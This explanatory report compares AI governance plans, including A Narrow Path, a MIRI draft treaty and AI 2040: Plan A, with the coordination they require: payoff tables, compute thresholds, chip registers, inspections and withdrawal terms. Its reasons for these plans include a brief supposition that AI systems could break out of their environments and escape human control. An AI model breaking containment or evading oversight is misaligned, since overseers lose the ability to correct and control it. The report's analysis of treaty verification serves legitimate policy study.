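# International coordination assumed in AI success plans, compared with nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements

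## What does it mean for an AI plan to assume coordination, and how can history test it?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers fear that humans would lose control of it. A success plan is a written account of how the world could get through the development of very powerful AI without catastrophe. *AI Success Models*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, describes such plans as the opposite of threat models, which describe how AI might lead to major problems.

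Many success plans include a step that no government can take alone. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both call for treaties that limit AI development worldwide. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, depends on a deal between the United States and China. Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed deterrence regime in which states do not bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. All four assume coordination, in that they work only if several states restrain themselves at about the same time, each expecting the others to do the same. Governments have attempted joint restraint with other dangerous technologies, and the record of those attempts can help test whether what the plans require is realistic.

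### Why one state is not enough

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argued for a global treaty because a superintelligence with goals hostile to human interests would threaten people everywhere, regardless of which country built it.

A state that stops alone also gains little. In the MIRI draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so a government checking compliance will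 probably need help from others.

Critics answer that a joint halt is desirable but unstable, because each state gains by carrying on while the others stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to ask when that is true. A simplified version of their model shows the mechanism. Take two evenly matched states, each of which can pause or race. Count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0, and a catastrophe as a loss of C, which falls on both states whoever caused it. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use, and a second racer adds nothing to the risk. A state that races alone always wins; otherwise the chances are even. One state's expected results are then:

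| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing as long as 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, which holds until C reaches about 2.3. Below that value, each state races whatever the other does, even though both would do better by pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the critics have in mind. Above that value, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government believes about the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that the race to superintelligence is one.

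The full model also varies the size of the leader's head start and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would require. In one resulting case, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause without needing any assurance. In a worse one, the leader pauses and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. Which case describes the real world depends heavily on C, which nobody can measure. Governments act on what their leaders believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing.

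Promises alone do little in the prisoner's dilemma, since each side gains by breaking them. In the trust dilemma, good evidence that the rival has stopped can be enough to persuade a side to stop too, so much of the argument over AI treaties is about such evidence.

### What dates and steps expose

The statement "the world agrees to slow down" is hard to dispute because it leaves out who agrees, how long the talks take, who approves the deal in each country, and what happens if one government refuses. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that planners write proposals as scenarios and ask at each point what happens next and whether every actor is still following its incentives.

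In the group's own draft, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country reached the "superhuman coder" milestone. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of this technology did not exist, so they added a crash programme, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. Putting the events in order helped them see that the verification tools had to come before the deal, which would have been easy to miss in a general argument for a pause.

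The group admits that the method has hazards. People tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and a smooth story can hide points its writers are still confused about. One reader of the essay also objected that governments do not reliably follow their incentives, so a scenario full of rational states may mislead. This is a reasonable objection and a good reason to look at past agreements, which show how governments actually behaved, including their vanity, delays and domestic politics.

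A success plan is usually a recommendation, so evidence that governments will probably ignore it does not refute it. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that events could prove wrong, but the project calls that scenario's successor "a recommendation, not a prediction". A recommendation still assumes that people can follow it, just as a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking assumes that the patient is able to stop. The AI Futures Project thinks its plan is plausible enough to aim for, which is a claim about what governments can do. If a plan has states signing in March and inspectors counting chips by September, a reader can check that timetable against how long comparable steps have taken. A missing precedent does not prove a step impossible, but it removes one reason for confidence.

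### Why planners count chips

Officials who want to slow AI need something they can count. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to count than data or algorithms, which anyone with access can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute a good point of control. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Sellers can keep chips from a buyer, officials can measure quantities of compute, and a handful of companies dominate key stages of production. Scher writes that one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, and guesses that about three factories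 in the world make the chips' central component.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a training run must be monitored or is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds, and Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

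The common unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation, and that concentration makes it feasible to count chips.

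Even a small omission could matter. If 30,000 H100s, or 0.2% of 15 million, each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, cited Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covered most, but not all, of the Claude models released that year, so the strongest ones may have used more.

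Compute thresholds also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so negotiators who want to keep a particular ability out of reach have to lower the threshold over time. But training runs are also growing, and Epoch AI warns that a large number of models will qualify under a fixed threshold unless regulators raise it. Regulators who only want to watch the few leading models can raise it, but negotiators of a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence cannot.

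### The life of a treaty

Diplomats first negotiate a treaty's text, including what states may not do, how to define the prohibited conduct, and who inspects. States then sign it. Signing usually declares an intention to join and does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms, but under the general law of treaties a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

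Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, normally given after approval at home. In the United States, the president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Its text sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. Negotiators sometimes also require ratification by particular states, which prevents the treaty from taking effect without its most important members but lets any one of them block it. States in a hurry can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while their legislatures deliberate. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, with the same obligations as other members.

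States then spend a long period complying, during which they change their laws, report what they hold and, under some treaties, admit inspectors. Many treaties permit withdrawal after a period of notice, commonly some months. The notice period matters little for most subjects, but in AI, if a rival is only six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, it could be as long as the whole lead.

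### Five measures and an invented treaty

Speed is the time between two named events. The choice of events matters because a treaty can take one year from first talks to signature and five more to enter into force, and states may need another decade to stop the activity it prohibits. Participation is the share of relevant states that have joined, with most weight given to states able to do what the agreement forbids. Coverage is the share of the relevant material or activity that the agreement regulates. It can be low even when every state has joined, for instance if the agreement exempts military laboratories.

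Verification is how parties check that others comply, such as through declarations, inspections and satellites. It has to work fast enough to warn of breakout, in which a party openly or secretly rushes to acquire the forbidden capability before others can respond. Duration is how long the parties keep to the restraint, which can be much shorter than the time the agreement stays legally in force.

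Suppose states negotiate a Convention on Large Training Runs. Talks open in January 2030, governments sign a year later, and the convention enters into force in January 2032 with fifty ratifications. By 2034, 190 of the world's 195 states belong to it. Diplomats could fairly call it quick and almost universal, but only four states have enough chips to train a model above the limit. One of them, Norland, owns 30 percent of the world's AI chips and has refused to join.

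The convention's members include 97 percent of all states, but only 75 percent of the states that could break the rule. The convention can cover at most 70 percent of the world's chips. Inspectors visit every declared data centre in the member states and find no violations, but they learn nothing about Norland. In 2035 Norland's engineers build the system that the convention was supposed to prevent, even though the convention is still in force and every party has complied with it.

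If the convention had regulated a pollutant that does more harm with every tonne, rules covering 70 percent of it could have prevented much of the damage. But a single superintelligence is enough to cause the disaster that the planners fear. Norland's refusal would probably have weakened the convention even earlier, because the other three capable states would have faced the second column of the payoff table, where racing is the better response to a rival that races.

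### Agreement without a text

The convention is an explicit agreement, in which the parties exchange written promises that they can cite. States can also restrain each other tacitly, without promises. Each holds back because it expects a damaging response if it acts, and each can see that the other has held back so far. Deterrence relies on this tacit restraint, and so would MAIM.

Parallel public pledges fall between the two. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies individually adopt "common limits". Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's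 loss curve and discussing the measure's drawbacks. The value of each company's pledge would depend on whether the others made theirs.

Governments that rely on tacit restraint don't have to draft or ratify a treaty, but they still need a common understanding. Each must know which acts would bring retaliation, believe that the rival would carry it out, and be able to see what the rival is doing. Without a written agreement, two governments can disagree about which acts are off limits and find out only after one of them has done something the other considers a violation.

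The five measures still apply, with some adjustment. Speed is the time from the first credible threat to the first visible restraint. Participation is the number of states that hold back, and coverage is the range of acts that would provoke a response. Verification depends on each state's own intelligence services, since no state has agreed to admit inspectors. Duration is the hardest to judge in advance, because a state that never promised anything can change course without notice.

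## What do A Narrow Path and the MIRI draft agreement require of states?

*A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft agreement both aim to use written rules and inspection to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. *A Narrow Path* begins with national laws and builds towards a treaty, while the MIRI draft begins with a deal between the United States and China that other countries later join.

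### The three phases of A Narrow Path

ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In the plan's first phase, Phase 0, governments immediately adopt laws strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 they create international institutions so that the controls survive geopolitical rivalry and attempts by rogue states or private groups to evade them. Phase 2 is the controlled development of very powerful AI, once scientists can measure intelligence and engineer systems that are safe by design.

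The Phase 0 laws must secure four conditions, which *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) describes as fairly costly and probably unpopular. AIs must not improve other AIs or be capable of breaking out of their environment. Developers must not build "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems for which nobody can give a robust argument that they will not use dangerous capabilities. Governments must also limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman. The ban on AIs improving other AIs would probably significantly affect ordinary work at AI companies. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code.

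Each country would need a regulator that politicians cannot easily overrule, with the power to shut down training runs, permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for national governments, sets thresholds for the licences. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need another, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the second threshold is about 100 H100s. A data centre of that size would have to run at full speed for more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so regulators would know about it long before it could finish a large training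 run.

Phase 0 can stop "anyone" from building superintelligence only if every country able to build it has effective laws, but the institutions meant to make countries comply are not set up until Phase 1. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique written for a policy exercise that ControlAI co-hosted, argues that a treaty would need sanctions for defectors and rewards for members from the start. Possible rewards include access to advanced chips and a role in GUARD, the global project on safe AI that the plan places in Phase 1. The restraint would also have to last 20 years, or five American presidential terms, and so outlast the governments that agreed to it.

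The same critique examines whether Phase 0 would work in China's political system. The plan depends on independent regulators, but regulators in China answer to the Party. Local officials may be a bigger problem, because their careers depend on growth and investment. Between 2013 and 2017, while Beijing was trying to reduce air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that brings their province money and prestige.

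*Local detours on a narrow path* finds a more promising model in China's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects alongside Chinese agencies that sit inside Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could likewise require national agencies to be competent and open to outside inspection, instead of requiring them to be independent. This modest change to the plan would help against cheating by companies and provinces. It would help less against cheating by the national leadership, which the paper expects to become more tempting as China learns to make its own advanced chips. The paper adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

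### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes how the organisation hopes to turn these proposals into law. Campaigners write policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask them to take a position. Individual countries would legislate first and build pressure for a treaty. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In the terms of the earlier payoff table, the campaign aims to raise lawmakers' estimate of C, the loss from a catastrophe, until mutual restraint looks attractive to them.

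In a British pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed, backed the campaign. The coalition later grew to more than 110 British lawmakers. ControlAI (2026) says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. Canadian MPs from several parties and a group of senators have endorsed ControlAI's call for an international "trust but verify" regime.

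Also in March 2026, British MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes it as the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, but the Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared. The evaluation also found that supporters' emails did little compared with briefings. More than 10,000 emails produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

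This is fast progress for a small organisation, but briefings, signatures and debates do not bind any AI developer. ControlAI has concentrated on Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, where elected politicians can take up a cause in public. There is no obvious way to do the same in China, and the eventual treaty would need China's agreement.

### Who would run the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft of November 2025 gives China a leading role from the start. China and the United States form an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and decides by consensus. They can admit other members later. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules, and either council member can veto its decisions. Governments would have to build this agency from scratch. Article III of an earlier draft, on the website of the book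 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could assign some functions to the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old.

Vetoes probably make the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, but also harder to enforce against them. Any party may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for the inspection. But the council approves these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. The host must also approve the inspectors.

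Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would each run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body learns. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and forbid parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project and China refused an inspection, the United States would have to rely on these sources.

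### Limits on training and a search for chips

The MIRI draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. For permitted runs of 10²² FLOP or more, developers must report their code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. They also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, even when the company is American. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

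These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train larger successors. ControlAI's brief would require a licence for training only above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft stops training altogether. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the limits low enough to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

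Inspectors can enforce the limits only if they know where the chips are. The MIRI draft agreement gives each party 120 days after entry into force to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, list it, and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make up roughly a millionth of the world stock that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. The draft bases this threshold partly on its training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

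Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power consumption. The authors think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On the same assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A few undetected clusters of this size could therefore be used to violate the ban, but would not necessarily allow anyone to build superintelligence, at least while dangerous AI still takes very large training runs.

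Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs to a shared facility and use them remotely, and some countries might first have to build one. Scher and colleagues consider a staged process, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but they worry that a staged search would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

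After the search, parties must update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body coordinates monitoring of chip factories, and production must stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. If inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre is complying, its owner must switch off the chips. Built-in monitoring could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but the MIRI draft agreement estimates that it will take two to five years to develop. The draft also allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence facilities, and acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair.

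### Limits on research

Chip controls do not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover work on more powerful or efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would supervise some of this work and ban the rest. Parties would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

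Under the MIRI draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think governments could track a significant fraction of the top researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. The draft agreement cites wartime and Cold War controls on nuclear research as precedents.

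### Enforcement, duration and exit

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. In an emergency, or if those measures fail, Article XII permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities, including in countries that never joined. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. States have attacked nuclear sites before, but parties to this agreement would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured strike. The agreement's own council reviews each action afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, it could hardly rule against the United States or China without that country's own vote.

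The restrictions have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades, and suggest lifting it only once certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists a review conference every three years and a 12-month notice period for withdrawal. During that period, the departing country must help the others ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A government leaving to race for superintelligence would have little reason to help, so this clause probably also depends on the threat of force.

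### The missing political will and the staged route

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In mid-2025 they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development. They also accept that the agreement would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and MIRI suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could change the politics quickly. There are signs of growing support in Washington. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that Senator Sanders wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His bill has not become law, and an American ban would not by itself commit China to one.

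MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its whole draft agreement at once, so it describes a gradual route. In its summary, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking its own chips and research, and work begins on verification methods. They then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems, and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits on training and test verification together. Finally, they turn the limits into an international agreement. Other countries join, and the members try to persuade holdouts to accept it.

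Scher and colleagues argue that a gradual approach is closer to how governments have reached past arms control agreements. But they warn that delay makes verification harder, because chips spread to more places and governments that see AI as a source of power may build secret facilities. If AI systems become good at AI research, inspectors will have to check what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously good at AI research. The feasibility of their inspection scheme depends on that assessment, which is now more than a year old.

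The staged route therefore takes time that the authors think is scarce, and its first two stages don't require anyone to train smaller models. But governments could hardly skip those stages, because two countries that have never counted their own chips would struggle to inspect each other's.

### States outside the agreement

Critics object that a treaty would restrain only the countries that sign it. Reckless states would carry on while careful ones stopped, and governments that foresaw this would refuse to join. MIRI takes the objection seriously and adds further problems. Researchers could move to countries without restrictions, companies could send banned work abroad, and firms facing cheaper foreign competitors would lobby their governments to stay out of the treaty. Members would also have to pay to monitor non-members, which would burden small countries most.

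MIRI replies that the coalition does not need every state, because it can control the hardware. Nearly all advanced AI processors come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the specialised memory these processors use. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art chips. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to supervised computing power and technical help, while countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, sabotage.

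This is a good answer to the fear that a country with few chips would overtake the rest. It works less well against a country that already has many, such as the fictional Norland, because export controls would take years to have much effect. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join. The coalition could manage without most governments, but it would need the United States and China, as well as the cooperation of the few places that make essential equipment. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its participation. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

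MIRI wants the agreement to have at least as much adherence as the NPT. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They require that nobody build superintelligence even once, and membership on the scale of the NPT would not ensure that without effective chip controls and a willingness to use force.

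### The steps and how complete each must be

| Plan and step | Who must act | Date or duration | Required completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0: ban four kinds of dangerous AI and license developers | National governments, through independent regulators | Start immediately; hold for 20 years | Every country where someone could build superintelligence |
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 1: create international institutions | States, including the United States and China | After Phase 0 | Enough to withstand great-power rivalry and rogue projects |
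| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 2: develop powerful AI under human control | Scientists and governments | After Phase 1 has produced a stable system | No rogue superintelligence project anywhere |
| Direct Institutional Plan: pass national laws, then press for a treaty | Lawmakers in individual countries | National laws first | Enough countries to bring about a treaty |
| MIRI: build confidence and test verification | United States and China | Before the full agreement | Both countries |
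| MIRI: set up the Executive Council and technical body | United States and China | Under the full agreement | Both countries, with a veto each |
| MIRI: find and consolidate chips | Every party | Within 120 days of entry into force; new register at least every 90 days | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| MIRI: ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² | Every party, for everyone in its jurisdiction | Potentially decades | Every run, apart from approved exceptions |
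| MIRI: monitor chip production | Chip-making countries and the technical body | Continuous | Every new AI chip |
| MIRI: restrict research | Every party | Potentially decades | All work that brings superintelligence closer or weakens verification |
| MIRI: admit challenge inspectors | The country under suspicion | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Any suspected site, up to 20 inspections per country per year |
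| MIRI: stop violators and outsiders | Any party, with sanctions first and force as a last resort | Until the threat ends | Every attempt, anywhere in the world |
| MIRI: withdraw | The departing country | 12 months' notice | No remaining capacity to build superintelligence |

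## What does AI 2040: Plan A require of the United States and China?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed that companies keep developing AI under joint American and Chinese supervision, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. This is less drastic than the MIRI draft agreement, which would halt the training of larger AI systems, possibly for decades. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues wrote *AI 2040* as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements.

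### The scenario in order

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election and the candidates make bold proposals, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes the motive for a deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Several alarming AI releases have persuaded American officials that they are losing control of events, but analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees in 2029.

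According to an outside reader's *Executive summary*, the plan opens with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure and stopping all new training runs. Inspectors probably check that data centres are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, supports this openness because he thinks it would improve safety research, let outsiders spot dangerous practices, and show the public what values companies put into their systems.

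| Date | Event in the scenario | What the two governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The deal | Declare computing sites, stop new training and negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes and speeds up | Inspect each other's data centres; raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate |
| 2031 | A Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job | Agree to ban the technique |
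| Mid-2030s | AI matches the best human experts | Stop raising the ceiling |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Vast numbers of AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres | Keep the pause going through mass unemployment |
| 2040 | Researchers become confident that the systems are safe, and superintelligence follows | Give AI the final say over the use of nuclear weapons |

The United States and China would have to maintain a very intrusive agreement while their societies changed faster than any society has before. Even with the slowdown, AI 2040: Plan A projects economic growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still in paid work by 2036–37. A dividend from the AI economy would replace lost wages.

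The last step would require both governments to surrender much more power than the MIRI draft agreement would, which asks governments to accept foreign inspectors. Alexander explains that the American president and China's leader would continue to make day-to-day policy, but an AI system could refuse an unjustified order to launch nuclear weapons.

### Finding the chips

Plan A, like the MIRI draft agreement, depends on knowing where the chips are. Alexander thinks new chips would be easy to track. The United States and China would order the few firms that design or make them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, to supply only licensed customers, and each country would send auditors to check. He says all these firms are in the United States, China or a tightly controlled "client state". That is too simple, because TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, whose disputed status also complicates the MIRI draft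 agreement.

Existing chips are harder to find, but most of them are in huge data centres. Inspectors would trace the rest through chip companies' sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that this search would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Owners would then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors could install and check monitoring equipment. According to 80,000 Hours, the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

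Alexander treats the remaining 1.5 percent as chips that a cheating government has hidden from its rival. At that rate, the United States could hide ten times as many chips as China, because it starts the scenario with about 80 percent of the world's AI compute and China starts with 8 percent. If those shares applied to the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026, China could hide about 18,000 and the United States about 180,000. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, China's hidden chips would take about 64 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the American ones about six.

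A country that cheated could therefore train a large model in secret. AI 2040: Plan A treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster, as the greater worry. By its calculation, a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion that gave its government a decisive advantage. Such a project would have far less compute than the open ones, and the gap would widen. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If a country's stock grew at that rate, hidden chips equal to 1.5 percent of its original stock would equal only 0.015 percent of the larger one.

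This estimate could fail if researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI. One reader of the launch announcement objected that limits on giant data centres do little good if scientists can still publish such a method, because a superhuman system might then run on modest hardware. Total research transparency adds to this risk, because a secret project could read everything the open projects publish. Replying for the AI Futures Project, an author said that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The authors are open to restricting what researchers may tell each other, but worry that this would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

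The estimate of a decade depends heavily on what share of algorithmic advances work only at large scale. Another reader put the share at around 90 percent, in which case a small project could make little use of the advances it read about. If the share is much lower, a decade is an overestimate.

### Three years to build the system

In July 2026 Alexander thought the monitoring technology would be ready in one or two years. In the scenario, the two countries agree to use it in 2029. That would give engineers and governments about three years to get from prototypes to a register of almost every AI chip in the world. A president who took office in January 2029 would have less time, unless the previous administration had already started.

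*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes starting with a crude deal. Ajeya Cotra's *total research transparency would be nice* describes a stopgap that governments put together in a rush and gradually turn into a mature regime. This is sensible, because checking that nobody is training a new model should be easier than checking how companies train one. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building equipment for this first stage now, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to running models rather than training them.

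If control of the factories worked from the beginning, chips missed in the first search would matter less each year. In AI 2040: Plan A, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so chips that existed at the start of 2030 would make up less than 1 percent of the total three years later. A government that secretly diverted 1.5 percent of the chips made in 2032 would gain about a hundred times as much computing power as one that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips in 2030. A failure to control the factories, which Alexander considers the easy part, would therefore do the most damage.

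The monitoring would also reach ordinary people. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that governments could physically read almost everything that passes through an AI system, when nearly all business and politics would depend on AI. Kokotajlo says that customers' conversations would stay private. But according to the essay, the plan guarantees full privacy on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and partial privacy on 100 million, while up to 100 billion would have none. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power were private. He accepted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and then drop its privacy rules, but thought the same was true of the alternatives.

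### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A holds back AI research but lets the stock of chips grow, so a collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous every year. Tom Davidson compares the new chips to flammable material in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under Plan A, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, so the explosion would be 25 times faster and would take two weeks instead of the year it would have taken without the deal. By 2040 the world has 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030, so the explosion would be about 600 times faster and would take less than a day.

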